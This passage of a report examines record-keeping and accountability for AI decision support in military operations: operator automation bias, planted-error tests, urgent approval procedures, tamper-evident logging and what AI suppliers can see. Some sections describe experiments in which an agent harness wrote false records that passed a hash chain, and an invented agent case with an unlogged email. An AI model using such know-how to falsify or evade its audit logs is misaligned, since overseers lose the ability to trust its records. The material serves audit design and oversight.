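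An older experiment found much more deference. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 people to identify targets as enemies or civilians in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw a rapid series of images, made a choice and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their choice 58.3 percent of the time. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 percent before the advice to 53.8 percent after it, which is close to chance.

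Much of the contrast may come from the tasks. Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made theirs uncertain and gave participants no way to check the answer, whereas the Australian cadets could usually rely on what they saw. Expertise may matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that evidence of automation bias was much weaker in studies that gave experts tasks resembling their real work. A force therefore cannot apply a rate from any of these experiments to its own headquarters and has to test its own staff on its own system.

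The aircraft and drone experiments recorded each person's answer before revealing the advice. A targeting program could likewise prompt the analyst for a brief assessment before showing its recommendation. The record would then show whether the analyst agreed with the system independently, changed their mind or had no opinion until the recommendation appeared. This takes time, so it suits planned operations better than urgent ones.

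### A test with planted errors

Reviewers cannot tell from the approval rate alone whether the system was accurate or the operator was inattentive. Suppose an AI system makes 500 recommendations in a month and the operator approves 490, or 98 percent. The operator may have rejected the only ten that were wrong. But if 50 were wrong and the operator rejected ten more or less at random, about 49 errors got through.

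In an exercise, trainers can create 500 recommendations of which they know 25 are wrong. Suppose the operator again approves 490.

| Recommendation | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 470 | 5 | 475 |
| Planted error | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| All | 490 | 10 | 500 |

The approval rate has not changed, but the trainers now know that the operator missed 80 percent of the errors. A careful operator who caught 23 errors and wrongly rejected two good recommendations would have approved 475. Because there were only 25 errors, the operator's long-run miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61 to 91 percent, though even 61 percent would be alarming.

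The test is fair only if the operator could have found the errors in the time available, so trainers should ask experienced analysts to try the cases first, without AI advice. The errors should also be realistic. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on decision support for medical emergencies, gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones, and placed the wrong ones in borderline cases to make them look like natural mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems, so some errors should come after a long run of good advice.

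An exercise can also help reviewers interpret live records. If the operator opened the source image before catching each of the five errors, but opened it for only two of the 20 they missed, an unopened image in a live record is a more serious warning sign. If the operator opened every image and still missed the errors, the unit may need better training or clearer images, and reviewers can learn little about the quality of that operator's checks from the log of opened files.

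Errors planted to test operators do not belong in live operations, because an operator who approves one could cause a strike on a family's home or send a convoy to a broken bridge. Software could block the order at the last moment, but lives would then depend on the block working every time. False targets could also spread to maps that other units use, and an operator who expects fakes may dismiss a real threat.

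For live work, a force can instead give a random sample of past recommendations to another analyst, who judges them from the saved material without seeing the original decision. If the two analysts often disagree, the force has a reason to investigate, but agreement is weaker evidence because both may have made the same mistake.

### Procedures for urgent approvals

In The Cove's 02:47 scenario, a commander has ninety seconds to approve a strike. The Cove proposes several procedures that units could try, but leaves the details to each unit. The times in the table are rough estimates based on ordinary speaking speed, and units should check them with a stopwatch.

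| Procedure | What people do | Entry it leaves | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken confirmation | The operator reads out the recommendation, confidence score, model and data origin; the commander acknowledges each | Audio of both voices, with times | 15 seconds |
| Flag for doubtful data | Someone marks data of unknown or partner origin, or a recently updated model | The type of flag, who set it and when | None if software sets it beforehand, otherwise about 3 seconds |
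| Second approver | Another authorised person reviews strikes above a set level of risk | A second name, what that person saw, and their decision | 25 to 60 seconds, longer if nobody is available |
| Legal officer's questions | The legal officer works through five questions and the commander acknowledges them | Five answers and any reservations | 30 to 45 seconds |

Even at the lowest estimates, completing all four items in turn would take 70 of the ninety seconds. The second approver and the legal officer should therefore listen to the spoken confirmation and begin work at the same time. The Cove also suggests a shorter version for urgent cases, in which the commander signs a checklist of the four items.

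Spoken confirmation shows that the commander heard the score and the model's name, but not that they understood either. After a hundred repetitions, "point nine four, acknowledged" may become a reflex. Repetition also weakens the doubtful-data flag, which changes the paperwork and can trigger a later review but does not stop a strike. In a coalition headquarters where partners supply most of the data, nearly every target would have a flag, and people would soon ignore it. Separate flags for "partner data" and "model updated this week" would give a reviewer more information.

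A second approver's opinion is better evidence if they review the material before learning what the first person decided. Otherwise they may defer to a colleague, especially a senior one. The program should save both opinions even when the commander settles a disagreement between them.

The legal officer asks whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate, where the data came from, and whether Australian rules of engagement permit the strike. The last question, after these, is what the commander would ask if they had ten more seconds. It is probably the most useful for a reviewer, because it is harder to give a routine answer and a good answer identifies the doubt that remained. If the commander replies "whether anyone is in the courtyard" and goes ahead, the record shows that they knew about the gap.

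### Burden, defensive writing and surveillance

Keeping a record by hand could distract an officer from an urgent decision, so software should do most of the recording. *Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) describes an experimental command system that let one operator manage 17 uncrewed vehicles in a 2018 exercise. One part takes the operator through nine required steps before releasing a weapon, and another explains, on request, where a recommendation came from. A system like this could record the time of every step and every request for an explanation without adding to the operator's work.

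The person still has to give the reason, but a ten-second spoken note has room for about 25 words. The officer choosing a road for the fuel convoy might say, "Northern road, because it's shorter and the southern one is closed to us. I haven't seen an engineers' report since midnight." If even that would delay an urgent action, the officer can record the note immediately afterwards, marked with the time it was recorded, so that a reviewer can tell whether the officer might already have known the result.

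People who expect an investigation may write their reasons to protect themselves. "I considered all available information and took every feasible precaution" sounds responsible but gives a reviewer nothing to check. Such wording is harder to use when people are asked for the fact that mattered most and their biggest remaining doubt. A reviewer can then compare their answers with the automatic log. If an officer cites drone footage that the log shows nobody opened, the officer needs to explain how they knew what it showed. Some people will still write defensively, particularly in a unit that punishes them for admitting doubt.

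Detailed logs of what staff open, and for how long, are a form of surveillance. Gaetjens and colleagues expect future command systems to monitor the operator's state as well, which could mean tracking eye movements or signs of fatigue. Staff may reasonably fear that a supervisor will use this data to rank them. They may also adapt to the measurements, for example by leaving a file open for 60 seconds just to satisfy a rule that requires that long on each target.

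A force can reduce these problems by recording actions that bear on the decision, such as opening a report, and leaving out bodily data unless it has a specific need. It can use an operator's heart rate to warn of exhaustion during a shift without keeping the readings for years. Commanders should also avoid setting minimum viewing times and keep these logs out of routine performance reviews. Team totals are enough to show that approvals are getting faster, and an investigator can open an individual's log after an incident or a specific complaint.

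## Keeping records complete and intact in the field

Suppose the officer plans the next fuel convoy on a tablet in the lead vehicle, and ten minutes later the enemy jams the radio. For the moment, the tablet holds the only record of the decision. If the vehicle burns, the record is lost, and if the enemy captures the tablet, they may be able to read or change the record. A headquarters is less exposed to fire and capture, but engineers' reports may reach it on an unclassified network, orders on a secret one and an ally's intelligence on a third. The ally also decides what its own system saves.

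### What a poor link can carry

People and sensors produce far more data than a weak radio link can send.

| Flow | Assumptions | Volume per day |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 2,000 users, 40 AI exchanges each, 20 kB per exchange | 1.6 GB |
| Video | One feed at 5 Mbit/s, running all day | 54 GB |
| Radio link | 256 kbit/s, open for two hours | 230 MB |

Solozobov estimates that a full decision record takes up to 20 kB. A 5 Mbit/s video feed produces 0.625 megabytes a second, since there are eight bits in a byte.

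At these rates, the unit would need seven days of radio windows to send one day's text and 234 days to send one day's video. Compressing the text to a quarter of its size would still leave 400 MB. A headquarters with 2,000 users normally has a much better connection, so these figures apply when it has lost that connection. An outpost with 50 users and the same use per person would produce 40 MB of text a day and could send it in 21 minutes.

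The headquarters could send a short record of each exchange instead. Solozobov's minimal record takes up to 500 bytes, so records of the day's 80,000 exchanges would also take up to 40 MB. If the link carried only the audit trail, the other 190 MB would fit about 9,500 full records, or 12 percent of the day's exchanges. But orders and medical requests need the same link. With a quarter of the window, the trail gets 58 MB, which leaves room for fewer than 900 full records after the short ones. The unit therefore has to rank decisions by the harm they could do, and send the full record of a strike before the full record of an office summary.

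Even a 30-second video clip is 19 MB and takes ten minutes to send over the link, while a 500 kB still image takes 16 seconds. A SHA-256 hash of the clip is only 32 bytes and takes about a thousandth of a second. These figures suggest the following division.

| Material | What to send | What to keep on site |
|---|---|---|
| The newest entry's number and hash | Both, at once, and again every few minutes | A copy |
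| Decisions to use force, detain someone or release data to an ally | The full text record, at the first opportunity | The full record and the screen image |
| Other AI exchanges | A short record in the next window | The full text, until a drive or a better link can carry it |
| Video that informed a decision | One still and the clip's hash | The clip, with several minutes on either side |
| Other video | Nothing | The feed, until the unit needs the space |
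| Maps and manuals that the receiving headquarters already holds | The version number and hash | Nothing extra |

A hash can confirm that a clip is the original, but nobody can recreate the clip from it, so the hash is useless if the unit erases the only copy.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* includes an optional control under which a device stores its logs temporarily and transfers them to another system once the two can communicate. The device should delete its own copy only after the other system has returned a matching hash. Until then, a second copy in another vehicle protects the logs against fire. Couriers can also carry records on drives. A 2-terabyte drive holds 37 days of video from one feed, and a driver who delivers a full drive in ten hours moves data about 1,700 times as fast as the radio link.

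Delayed records need both the time of the event and the time of arrival, as do the reports behind a decision. A shortened record needs a label, such as the level-of-detail field in Solozobov's schema, so that a reviewer can tell whether the unit shortened it deliberately or data was lost.

### Clocks that disagree

Suppose an analyst's workstation logs the approval of a strike on a warehouse at 14:06:32, and the intelligence database logs a report of a family inside at 14:06:34. The approval seems to have come first. But if the workstation's clock is three seconds slow, the analyst approved the strike at 14:06:35 by the database's clock, one second after the report arrived. When two clocks may disagree by up to three seconds, a reviewer cannot reliably order events whose timestamps are less than three seconds apart.

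The order may not matter much for judging the analyst, who could not have read a report in one second. It matters more for judging the software, if its designers meant it to block approvals when new information about a target arrived.

Many devices set their clocks from satellite navigation signals, so jamming can leave those clocks to drift seconds apart. A cheap quartz clock might gain or lose 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day. Two such clocks drifting in opposite directions would be three seconds apart after 21 hours.

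NIST requires time stamps in Coordinated Universal Time, or with a known offset from it, and lets each organisation set how closely its clocks must agree. Another NIST control is for combining records from many systems into one trail whose times agree within a stated tolerance. When a device reconnects and corrects its clock, it should log the size of the correction and leave earlier time stamps unchanged, so that a reviewer can estimate how inaccurate they were.

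Version numbers are more reliable than clock times for showing which data an analyst used. Suppose the target file was at version 17 when the analyst opened it, and the report of the family created version 18. If the approval entry contains the number 17, the analyst approved the strike on the older data, regardless of the recorded times. Entry numbers establish the order of events on one device. Between devices, reviewers can use messages to establish the order, because a reply must come after the message it answers.

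### When logging fails

A log can fail because a disk fills up, a program crashes or a link breaks. NIST's control AU-5 requires an organisation to alert named people within a set time, then take further action of its own choosing. NIST's examples include shutting the system down, overwriting the oldest records and no longer generating records. An optional addition, AU-5(4), provides for a full or partial shutdown, or a mode with fewer functions, unless the organisation has another way to log. According to CSF Tools' *AU-5*, neither this addition nor AU-5(5), which covers backup logging, is in any of the standard baselines, so a force has to choose its own response.

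The Pentagon's configuration rules for software generally require a system to stop by default when audit logging fails. STIG Viewer's *The application must shut down by default upon audit failure* (2025) applies this rule to applications, except when availability is "an overriding concern". A rule for one version of Linux, reproduced by the security company Tenable, requires the computer to halt when the audit disk is full. If availability matters more and the unit has documented that decision with its security officer, the computer may alert staff instead. A database rule on STIG Viewer (2025) leaves the final choice to the application's owner, with the agreement of the official who authorised the system. Under that rule, complete records are expected to take priority mostly in systems below the highest category of mission importance. The most important military systems may therefore be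 the most likely to keep running without a complete log.

Time is the main difference between self-defence and deliberate planning. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 25 kilometres in 83 seconds, while staff planning tomorrow's strike can usually wait ten minutes for a technician.

| Response | Self-defence system on a ship | Planning tomorrow's strike |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | It prevents unrecorded engagements, but the crew could die while the system restarts | Nobody can approve a target without a record, and a short stop costs little |
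| Continue with an alarm | The ship keeps its defences, and the crew can start a voice recorder or a backup log | Work continues during a long outage, but staff may approve many targets before anyone repairs the log |
| Overwrite old entries | The newest data, which probably covers the attack, survives | Planning can continue, but the staff may lose the early intelligence behind the decision |

If logging fails on the ship, the best choice is to keep operating with an alarm and a small backup memory. The backup can overwrite routine sensor data but should keep the records from the minutes before and after any firing. NIST accepts that a backup may provide only part of the normal logging. For deliberate planning, the system should let staff read and draft but should block approvals until logging resumes. If that delay would endanger people, a named commander could authorise approvals on paper.

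How a system handles a full log also affects security. If it stops, an enemy who can flood the log can shut the system down. If it overwrites the oldest entries, an insider can flood the log to erase an embarrassing one. A safer rule is to overwrite only entries that another system has confirmed receiving, and to discard unused video before anything connected with a decision. ATO Pathways' *Shutdown System When Auditing Failures Occur* lists separate defence rules for overwriting the oldest records first and for queuing records locally until communications return. A device following both could overwrite records it has not yet sent, unless its designer makes an exception for them.

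A warning before the disk fills makes these choices less common. A vehicle computer with 32 GB of log space and one video feed fills up in about 14 hours. An alarm at 75 percent gives the crew more than three and a half hours to change the drive.

Logs can also lose entries when there is plenty of storage space. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues found that existing tamper-evident and ordinary logging systems lost 31 to 98 percent of entries under heavy load, while their own system, Nitro, lost almost none. These systems record operating-system events, which are far more frequent than an officer's decisions, but a busy sensor or a large group of agents could produce entries at a similar rate.

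### Detecting an alteration

A record is tamper-evident if a reviewer can detect later alteration or deletion. The usual method starts by hashing each entry together with the hash of the previous one. This creates a hash chain, in which each hash depends on all the entries before it.

In a simplified example with small numbers, the route planner logs three facts about the convoy decision as numbers. To compute each code, it multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the new number, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. For the first entry, it uses zero as the previous code.

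| Entry | Number logged | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Age of the road data, in minutes | 340 | 31 × 0 + 340 = 340 | 340 |
| 2. Warnings shown to the officer | 0 | 31 × 340 + 0 = 10,540 | 570 |
| 3. Road accepted (1 means northern) | 1 | 31 × 570 + 1 = 17,671 | 722 |

After the convoy has to turn back, a supplier's technician changes the second entry from 0 to 1, so that the program appears to have warned the officer. A reviewer recalculates the code for that entry and gets 571, but the log contains 570. If the technician changes 570 to 571, the third entry no longer fits, because its code should now be 753 and the log contains 722. If the technician also changes 722 to 753, the chain is consistent again, and a reviewer can discover the fraud only if somebody else kept the original final code, 722.

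The toy rule is too weak for real use. For example, 997 warnings would produce the same code as none. SHA-256 has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries that share a code.

*aiAuthZ*, a 2026 design for controlling what AI agents may do, uses a chain of this kind. Its checking program recalculates every code and reports the first break, identifying it as a missing entry number, an altered entry or a broken link to the previous entry. The program cannot detect a complete rewrite unless a copy of the latest code is held elsewhere.

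Digital signatures make a rewrite harder. The logging system signs the latest code with a private key, and a reviewer checks the signature with a matching public key that cannot create new signatures. The technician would need the private key to sign the false chain. NIST gives signed hashes as an example of protecting audit records. But a tablet that signs its own log has to contain the private key, so an enemy who captures the tablet may be able to sign false records.

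### Protecting entries made before capture

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a logging method for machines that an attacker may capture. The device and a trusted headquarters start with the same secret key. The device uses this key to compute an authentication code for the first entry's place in the hash chain. It then hashes the key to produce the next one and destroys the old key. It repeats this after every entry.

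If the enemy captures the tablet after the third entry, they find only the fourth key. Because hashing works in one direction, they cannot use that key to recover the first three or forge the codes that depend on them. Headquarters kept the starting key, so it can calculate all the later ones and check each entry. The device also encrypts each entry with a key derived from the same sequence, so the enemy cannot read the earlier entries either.

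The method depends on the device erasing its old keys. Schneier and Kelsey assume that the device holds its keys in short-term memory. Designers should keep them there too, because flash storage can retain copies of data after a program deletes it.

Anything the tablet writes after its capture is worthless as evidence, and no cryptographic method can stop the enemy from deleting the whole log. Headquarters can detect the deletion only if it knows which entries should exist. Zhao and colleagues describe a related attack on logs that store their authentication codes unencrypted. The attacker deletes the latest entries and restores an older code, so the log appears to have ended earlier. Nitro encrypts stored codes to prevent this. Sending headquarters the latest entry number also helps, because a log that ends at entry 380 is suspicious if headquarters has already received number 400.

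The tablet should report more often when capture is more likely. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that if an attacker might take over a machine as often as once a minute, the machine should send its entries at least that often. Suppose a patrol of ten people makes 400 AI exchanges in a ten-hour day. Reporting every ten minutes would leave up to about seven exchanges unprotected against deletion, and reporting every hour would leave up to about 40. But each transmission may help the enemy locate the patrol. A sensible compromise is to attach the latest entry number and hash to messages the patrol has to send anyway.

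Schneier and Kelsey also describe options for units with almost no connection. A courier can carry the messages that start a log, or someone can read a shortened code of about 22 digits over a voice line, though this offers less protection than a full hash. When two units meet, their devices can also exchange their latest codes, and each device records the other's code in its own log. If two convoys do this, anyone who rewrites the first convoy's entries from before the exchange also has to alter the second convoy's log to avoid detection.

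### Copies that somebody else holds

To prevent deletion, the force needs to store records on write-once media, which nobody can rewrite, or keep a copy in another place. NIST has optional controls for both. It says a USB drive with a write-protection switch does not count as write-once, because someone can switch the protection off.

The second copy must also be outside the control of anyone who might want to change the record. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log kept within the operator's organisation may be tamper-evident, but a reviewer still has to trust the operator. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes the same objection to an Amazon log service, which relies on Amazon's honesty and would therefore be a problem in a dispute with the company.

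If the force and the route planner's supplier blame each other for the failed convoy, neither should hold the only copy of the final code. An inspector general's office could keep a copy without seeing the underlying records, and the code itself reveals almost nothing about the operation.

Outside copies also expose two subtler frauds. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* notes that someone could restore an old but valid version of a log, or use the signing key to keep two valid versions with different histories. In either case, the log would pass every internal check, but a reviewer could detect the fraud by comparing its latest codes with those an outside witness received at the time.

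### Moving records between networks

A record that leaves its original system needs a chain of custody, a documented history of who held it and what they did with it. NIST's description covers each person who handled the evidence, the date and time they collected or transferred it, and why they transferred it. When information crosses between networks at different classification levels, the history should also name whoever reviewed and released the information. Another NIST control requires a check of the link between the reviewer and the material at the crossing point, to prevent anyone from altering the material between review and release.

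Equipment on the border of a secret network often lets data in but not out. The full decision record is therefore usually easier to assemble on the most highly classified network involved, while the other networks keep the correlation identifier and a note of the transfer. Transfer software may convert a document to a simpler format to remove hidden content. This changes the hash, and a reviewer might mistake the change for tampering, so the software should log both hashes and the conversion.

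A reviewer on a lower network sometimes needs part of a secret record. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a hash of each entry's content, not the content itself, so an administrator can erase old content without invalidating the chain. A force could use the same structure to release a copy without its secret passages.

But a hash does not hide a field that has only a few possible values, as *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* warns. If the field contains one of seven target names, anyone with the list can hash all seven and see which one matches. To prevent this, the system can add a long random number to each value before hashing it and keep that number on the secret network.

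Records from partners often don't name the people involved. According to NIST, the system where a request is first made usually records who made it, while systems in other organisations record only that it came from an authorised person. Australia's log of the 02:47 strike might therefore show that a partner analyst had reported no civilians, but not which analyst. If the partner will not share names, it could give each analyst a permanent code and keep the list of names and codes to itself.

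NIST suggests covering such matters in information exchange agreements. For a shared targeting system, the agreement should specify which entries each country keeps, how accurate its clocks must be and what format its records take. The partner could also send a hash of its supporting file with the 02:47 recommendation. If the partner produces the file a year later, a reviewer can use the hash to check that it is the same one, but the hash does not ensure that the partner will produce it.

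### What an intact chain cannot reveal

If the route planner showed the officer a warning but didn't log it, the toy chain would still pass every check. It would also pass if the engineers' feed had wrongly given the age of the road data as five minutes. The first entry would contain 5 instead of 340, and all the codes would be correct for the false number. Kelsey warned in an email, quoted by Travis H. in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), that cryptographic logs work only if the machine is still trustworthy when it writes them.

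Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to the log kept by a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the agent, and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its checks in all 28 runs. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* reports that a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28 false records.

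Such gaps also occur without interference. Dai and colleagues ran another widely used harness, SWE-agent, as released. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the saved records omitted tool calls the model had made. For example, when the model requested several calls at once, the harness rejected the request and recorded neither the request nor the rejection.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second log. Dai and colleagues made one careful change in each of 115 records, then asked people and AI models to judge which records had been altered. The model Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the clean ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37 percent and 10 percent, respectively. In a separate test, an automatic comparison with a log kept outside the harness detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised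 no false alarms on 84 clean records. The records in these tests came from coding tasks on test computers. On a jammed network, the second log will also have gaps, so a mismatch won't always mean tampering.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes an invented case in which an agent's signed and chained log passes its checks but contains three emails, while the mail gateway recorded four. The agent might have sent the fourth by another route, its log might have dropped an entry, or a person might have used the same account. Recording at the gateway which program sent each message could settle this in future. In the same case, an hour of approval records disappears when staff move data to new storage. A reviewer cannot conclude that nobody approved the email sent in that hour, only that no record survives. Units in the field should therefore log the start and end of every known outage,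 so that a reviewer does not treat a gap in the log during jamming as evidence that nothing happened.

A second log won't reveal an error if both logs rely on the same misleading source, such as drone footage in which a wooden decoy looks like a real target. To discover the mistake, a reviewer needs a radar image or a report from a patrol that walked up to the decoy.

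## Who holds the records and who may read them

A second log helps only if a reviewer can obtain it, and several organisations usually hold records of a single decision. When the officer used the assistant at 05:12 to plan the medical delivery, six organisations may each have kept part of the record. The table shows a typical division, though contracts and security rules differ.

| Holder | What it normally sees | What it normally lacks |
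|---|---|---|
| Unit | The request, the screen, the officer's reasons | The ally's sources, much of the software's configuration |
| Higher command | Mission orders, rules in force, intelligence, approvals | One officer's screen, unless the unit sends a copy |
| Cloud host | Accounts, times, storage and computing used | The meaning of files that it may not open or cannot decrypt |
| Integrator | Configuration, links between tools, fault reports | Orders and spoken advice |
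| Model supplier | How it trained and tested the model, which versions it delivered | On classified networks, often the prompts, the replies and their purpose |
| Ally | Its own sources, the terms on which it shared them, the messages it received | What the force did with its information |

If someone attacks the delivery on the road, investigators may suspect that the schedule leaked. The unit's log shows that the email left at 05:19, and the ally's log shows that two liaison officers opened it. The cloud host's log shows that a maintenance account copied the unit's mailbox at 05:40. An investigator without access to the host's log will probably suspect the liaison officers.

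All the entries exist, but perhaps nobody is allowed to read them together. The unit's lawyer may lack clearance for the ally's intelligence, and the ally's investigator has no right to see the unit's orders. Many intelligence services also apply originator control, under which whoever produced a piece of information decides who else may receive it. An investigator with an independent 90 percent chance of obtaining each of the six parts would have about a 53 percent chance (0.9⁶) of obtaining them all.

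A force can keep an index of which organisations hold entries for each correlation identifier, without the contents of those entries, so that investigators know whom to ask. Holders can also answer a narrow question, such as which accounts opened a particular attachment before 09:00, without handing over whole logs. These arrangements are easier to agree on before an incident, when no organisation has a reason to withhold records about it.

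### What Anthropic could see

A model's supplier may understand the model better than anyone else but know almost nothing about how the military uses it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 mentions agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on the Pentagon's classified networks. The public knows an unusual amount about one supplier, Anthropic, because its dispute with the Pentagon reached the courts.

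Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of work on national security systems. In a court filing that month, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the government warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations.

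The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, records as undisputed that Anthropic only provided the model to the department or a prime contractor. After that, the company could not view the department's prompts or access, alter or shut down the model. By the time of the order, the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic had a back door.

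Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, includes a program that records a risk score for prompts. Anthropic cannot read the scores, so anyone reviewing a military decision would have to request them from the force or its contractors. The program also cannot block anything, whereas Anthropic's safeguards in the commercial version can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene.

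Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two prohibitions or checking whether the department observed them. It could ask its partners, but asking was risky. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the use of its technology in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection. Under Secretary Emil Michael still cited the episode as a reason to fear that Anthropic might disable its software.

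Amodei's comments on the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, also show how little a supplier may know. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that in June he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. Amnesty International USA quotes his view that the strike did not breach the company's limits because "a human made that final call, not Claude". If Anthropic could not see the prompts, he could not have confirmed this from the company's own logs. The force, its cloud host or its integrator may still have saved a record.

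### What OpenAI's terms allow it to check

*Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a closer role for OpenAI, which provides its service only through the cloud, operates the safety software and keeps security-cleared employees "in the loop". OpenAI expects this to let it "independently verify" that the department respects three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. Its tools include classifiers (programs that sort requests by type), which it can update.

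Some limits are much easier to verify than others. The department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement, and a list of accounts might be enough to check that. The contract also prohibits "deliberate" tracking of Americans. A classifier can flag a request for someone's movements, but an investigator needs to know the officer's purpose and authority to distinguish surveillance from a search for a missing soldier. An investigator also cannot tell from a request to rank six vehicles by speed whether a weapon will act on the ranking.

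The contract passages that OpenAI published restrict how the department may use the company's models, but they mention no right for the company to read prompts or keep logs. A cleared employee who discovers a breach on a secret network may be unable to tell managers who lack clearance. OpenAI could terminate the contract over a breach, but only if someone with the authority to do so learns about it.

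### What Microsoft found without reading customer content

Cloud hosts can learn a lot from their business records. In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) responded to reports that the Israeli military was using its Azure cloud and AI services to target people in Gaza. It interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence of this. But it acknowledged that it could not see how customers used software on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry did in other companies' clouds.

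Fortune noted that Microsoft did not answer whether it or its outside firm had consulted the Israeli military. In eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?*, Hossam Nasr of the protest group No Azure for Apartheid accused the company of denying harm while admitting that it lacked insight into how its technology was used. Microsoft's finding of "no evidence" was probably accurate, but it meant little for systems that the review could not cover.

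On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Azure. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for another review, which examined the company's financial statements, emails and internal documents but none of the ministry's files. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including information on the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled the services concerned.

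Records of this kind can show how much storage a customer used, where, and which AI services it ran, but not whose calls the files contained or whether anyone used the files to choose a target. Smith said the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The investigators probably also learned from the article where to look, which would help explain why they found more than the earlier review did.

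Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. Microsoft is also reviewing how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries. Any supplier may face this problem when its employees owe secrecy to the customer they are supposed to help monitor.

### Reading records and controlling a system

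People arguing about suppliers often confuse access to records with control of a system. Microsoft switched off services without reading the customer's files, and an inspector might be able to read every file but have no power to switch anything off.

| Arrangement | Can the supplier read the military's requests? | Can it change or stop the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on classified networks | No | Not after deployment, but it trains each new version |
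| OpenAI's cloud agreement | Its classifiers can process them, but the published terms do not settle who may read them | It runs and updates the safety software, and can end the contract after a breach |
| Azure services for Israel's defence ministry | Microsoft's privacy commitments kept it from doing so in its reviews | Yes, it disabled some of them |

According to Crowell & Moring, NSPM-11 rules out unapproved changes and tells agencies to make sure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system. That does not prohibit a supplier from reading logs, although secrecy rules often will. OpenAI's classifier updates could be a harder case, because a stricter classifier might block requests that worked the day before.

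Two courts, applying different laws, differed on Anthropic's remaining influence. The California court set aside one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, finding no basis to suspect that the company would sabotage its models. It noted that the department tests each new version and decides when to deploy it. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a broader law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny, the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version and that the military cannot keep using an old one indefinitely. The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its restrictions.

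Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Neither ruling gave suppliers a right to read records of military use.

### Should suppliers be able to verify their limits?

Suppliers have practical reasons to want some form of verification, and a limit that nobody can check does little to protect people. In January 2026 Amodei told the department that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail. A company also needs to hear about failures before it can correct them. When a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem after learning of it.

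The government fears that a supplier's checks could become a veto. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. A commander with ninety seconds to decide could not do that. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted by MeriTalk, said operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

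Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate their terms. The government's objection is strongest when a supplier wants to approve uses during an operation, and weaker when someone else checks them afterwards. For example, a cleared inspector could examine a random sample of uses each quarter and tell the supplier only whether any had breached an agreed limit. The supplier would not see any prompts and commanders would not have to wait for approval, but the supplier would have to trust the inspector.

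### The case for limiting access

Sharing records even with honest readers creates risks, because each additional copy gives spies another chance to steal them. Prompts can reveal what a force knows and what it is still trying to find out. Search results can identify an informant or show that the force has intercepted a particular radio. A leaked list of possible targets would warn the people on it.

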